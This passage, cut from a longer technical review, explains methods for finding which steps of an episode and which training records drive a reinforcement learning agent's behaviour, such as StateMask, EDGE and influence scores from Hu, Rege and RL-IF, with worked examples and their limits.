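| Pong | −65.5 | −63.0 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (runner and blocker) | −35.1 | −2.6 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
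| Connect 4 | | −33.3 | −26.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | | −0.3 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | | −70.0 | −77.3 | −83.0 |

Random actions did the most damage at the steps StateMask chose in every game, though its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II is small compared with the variation between runs. EDGE's result for the runner was 35 points in its own paper but under 3 in the repetition. The two experiments changed different numbers of steps, and a gap this large suggests that the results depend heavily on the setup. Neither paper's main comparison includes randomly chosen steps, so it's unclear how much of the damage random actions would cause at any steps.

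Cheng and colleagues also showed videos with the marked steps to 41 people. StateMask's explanation matched intuition best for 71 percent of them when the agent was close to optimal, and for 59 percent when the agent was weaker. These answers measure whether people find the explanations convincing, but they don't show whether the explanations are faithful.

A later method, *RICE* (2024), trains the mask with the standard PPO algorithm and gives it a bonus for every random action. Its explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's, and *RICE* reports much faster training.

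Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can miss important steps whose effects cancel out. If a random action at one step lowers the return by 3 points and a random action at another raises it by 3, the mask can randomise both without changing the return. StateMask may also handle redundant steps poorly. If a car has two chances to brake and needs only one, the mask can randomise either but not both, and which one it marks as important may be random.

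### Preserving the return instead of the actions

StateMask's objective reflects a broader argument that explanations of outcomes should not be judged only by how well they reproduce the agent's actions, as many aim to do. An agent can earn the same return with different actions, and a few changed actions can ruin a game. For example, a simplified agent might match the original in 99 percent of the 4,500 decisions in a five-minute Atari game. The other 45 decisions might be harmless if the ball is far away each time. But if they occur in a row as the ball arrives, the simplified agent departs from the original for three seconds and probably misses. ReShap's decision tree for Lunar Lander had a similar problem, since it usually copied the agent's action but earned far less.

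Explanations of inputs could use the same standard by looking for the parts of the screen that the agent needs to keep its return. SVERL's outcome scores do this for small sets of features. Doing it for a full screen is much harder because, in most games, gradients can't pass from the return back to the pixels. The explanation then has to be learned by trial and error, as StateMask's mask is, and each trial requires playing the game.

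Preserving the average return is also a weak requirement for explaining a single game. An altered agent could have the same average return as the original but win and lose different games, so someone investigating a crash would still have to replay that episode.

### Scoring training records with gradients

The cause of a crash can also lie in training, long before the episode began. PPO trains in rounds. In each round, the agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then updates its weights on that batch. Each record in the batch contains one state, the action taken, the reward, and estimates such as the advantage.

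Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, score each record by whether it pushes the weights in a direction that increases a chosen target f. The score is the inner product of two gradients:

score(z) = ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z)

Here L(θ, z) is the PPO objective for record z, and training adjusts θ to increase this objective. The table shows the calculation for a network with three weights.

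| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the target | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient for record A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Gradient for record B | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 − 2 + 0 = −4 |
| Gradient for record C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 |

With a step size of 0.01, training on record A raises the target by about 0.03 and training on record B lowers it by about 0.04. Training on record C changes two weights, but the effects of those changes on the target cancel out. In a network with 1.69 million weights, the calculation still gives one number per record.

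These scores fail the equivalence test, as plain gradients do. That may be acceptable here, because the scores describe how training affects a particular set of weights, and equivalent networks can respond differently to training.

To explain an action, Hu and colleagues use the logarithm of its probability as the target. To explain the return, they use a substitute that needs no further play:

f(θ) = average of log π(a | s) × Â(s, a)

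The score uses an estimated advantage and an average over the same batch of records. A record gets a low score if its effect on training opposes that of most of the batch. Low scores can therefore reveal a few misleading records, but probably not an error that most of the batch shares.

### Diagnosing and filtering experience

In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, Hu and colleagues checked the advantage estimates by simulating many continuations from each state and action. The estimates for the most harmful records often had large errors, and many had the wrong sign, so training rewarded bad moves and punished good ones. In a similar game, an action that turned the agent away from the goal still received a positive advantage.

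They also followed how a driving agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or other actions with a negative one, regardless of the traffic situation. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, which suggests that the agent had begun to tell situations apart. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and hard to interpret.

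As a more practical test, Hu and colleagues removed harmful records from each batch before training on it. The agents matched the performance of standard training in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the benefit didn't come from using less data. However, they tried several values for the share of harmful records to remove and reported the best. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some, probably because the effects of records don't simply add together.

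The method also sped up training to make a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic. Filtering removed about half of the data, and the total running time fell to about a quarter of the original. Here each record is a whole answer, so its score doesn't identify which words were responsible.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score describes a record's effect on the current round of updates, not how the finished agent would differ if it had been trained without that record.

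### Two meanings of removing a record

In ordinary supervised learning, removing one training example leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, removing one record of experience would change what the agent learns, and therefore how it acts and what data it collects afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) therefore distinguishes two effects of skipping the update from a record: how the final agent would differ if it still trained on the same later data, and how it would differ if it collected new data.

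The answers can be opposite. Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines. Machine A always pays 1, and machine B pays 1 on 95 percent of pulls. The learner starts with a 25 percent chance of choosing A. It chooses A and wins, which raises that chance to 50 percent. It then pulls once more and updates again. Under Rege's update rule, a win adds η/p to the log-odds of the chosen machine, where p was the probability of choosing it, so a win has a larger effect when the choice was less likely. The table uses η = 0.275 for the first update and η = 2 for the second.

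| Second pull | Probability with the first record | Probability without it | Final chance of A with the record | Final chance of A without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pays | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| B, pays | 0.475 | 0.713 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| B, doesn't pay | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The first record was very helpful, because it led the learner to try A again. With the record, the final chance of choosing the better machine averages 0.512. If the record is removed and the learner makes a new second pull, it chooses A only a quarter of the time, and the average falls to 0.275. If the record is removed but the second pull is kept as it was, the average is 0.516, which makes the record look slightly harmful.

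Rege proves that such a reversal can also happen when the weight of a record changes only slightly. The paper's informal explanation uses a pull that earns no reward, but such a pull doesn't change the learner under this update rule. The proof uses a rewarded pull. Another theorem states that knowing the result for every possible fixed continuation isn't enough, in general, to answer the second question, because those results don't show how a changed learner would alter the data that the environment produces.

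Many environments respond only to the agent's actions, so researchers can reweight the recorded data if they know the action probabilities. In the slot machine example, pulls of A get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and pulls of B get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which turns the first column of probabilities into the second. Over an episode, the weights for all the decisions multiply. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 4,500 decisions, the product is about 3 × 10¹⁹, so a few long episodes could dominate the estimate.

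The example also depends on an unusually large second update. Rege proves that the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the action probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Keeping the later data fixed may therefore be a reasonable approximation when each update is small.

### Following a record's influence through later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tried to estimate the answer to the second question without retraining. They start with the small change Δ in the weights that results from leaving out one record, and follow it through each later update:

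Δ_new = (I − ηH/b)Δ + BΔ₀

The first term describes how later training shrinks or enlarges the change. Here η is the learning rate, b is the batch size, and H holds the second derivatives of the loss, summed over the batch. In a network with a single weight, if ηH/b is 0.2, each update shrinks the change to 80 percent of its previous size, leaving about 11 percent after ten updates. The second term describes the effect of collecting different data, where Δ₀ is the change in the weights at the start of the round. The score is the inner product of the final Δ with the gradient of the target.

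In Lunar Lander, some records that looked harmful over one round turned out to help over several. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining agents. For two simulated walking robots, they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times for each subset with newly collected data, and compared the measured effects with the predicted ones. In FrozenLake they removed single records. The table shows the correlations.

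| Task | Gradient inner product | RL-IF with later data fixed | Full RL-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| FrozenLake | 0.538 | 0.461 | 0.687 |

RL-IF is clearly better than the simple inner product for the two robots, but its correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the predicted ranking accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in the measured ranking, although some of that variation is noise from retraining. In FrozenLake, the estimates for the two simpler methods are too uncertain to rank them.

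Accounting for new data made almost no difference for the robots, but it may have helped in FrozenLake. This fits Rege's result, since the learning rate was 50 times higher in FrozenLake. Another possible reason for the small difference is that RL-IF underestimates the effect of new data. In practice, it accounts for how a changed policy would act in the recorded states, but not for the different states the policy would reach.

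Liu and colleagues then used the version that needs less computation, which holds later data fixed, to filter experience over windows of up to five rounds. On six tasks, their agents needed 25 to 55 percent less data than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Calculating the scores and training again on the filtered data made each round take 62 to 128 percent longer, so the total time to reach the same performance ranged from 36 percent less to 16 percent more. Better training is only indirect evidence that the individual scores are right. On two of the tasks, progress was slow and erratic when the window had a fixed length.

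### Fewer components and less detail

EDGE and StateMask avoid much of the problem of high dimension by scoring whole steps instead of individual inputs. A five-minute Atari game has 4,500 decisions but about 127 million combinations of a decision and an input number. A high score identifies a moment, but not the object, unit or weight that made the agent act as it did. EDGE's fixed weights also don't reflect differences between episodes. Someone could use StateMask to find the decisive moment, then change individual objects at that moment and continue the game after each change to measure the effect on the return.

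Scoring training records only partly avoids this problem. The inner product reduces any number of weights to one score, but that score doesn't show which weights carried the influence. There can also be more records than weights. The Ant agents trained on 4,096 records in each of 500 rounds, or about 2 million in total, which is more than the number of weights in the standard Atari network. Hu and colleagues keep the number manageable by looking at one round at a time, and Liu and colleagues look at no more than five, so neither method can trace an agent's later habits to an experience from early training.

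Larger components, such as the steps of an episode, also interact. A mistake at one step may matter only because of a mistake at another, and even 4,500 steps form about 10 million pairs. StateMask accounts for some of these interactions by randomising many steps together, but it gives each step only one score. Two steps that matter only in combination can therefore look the same as two that matter separately.
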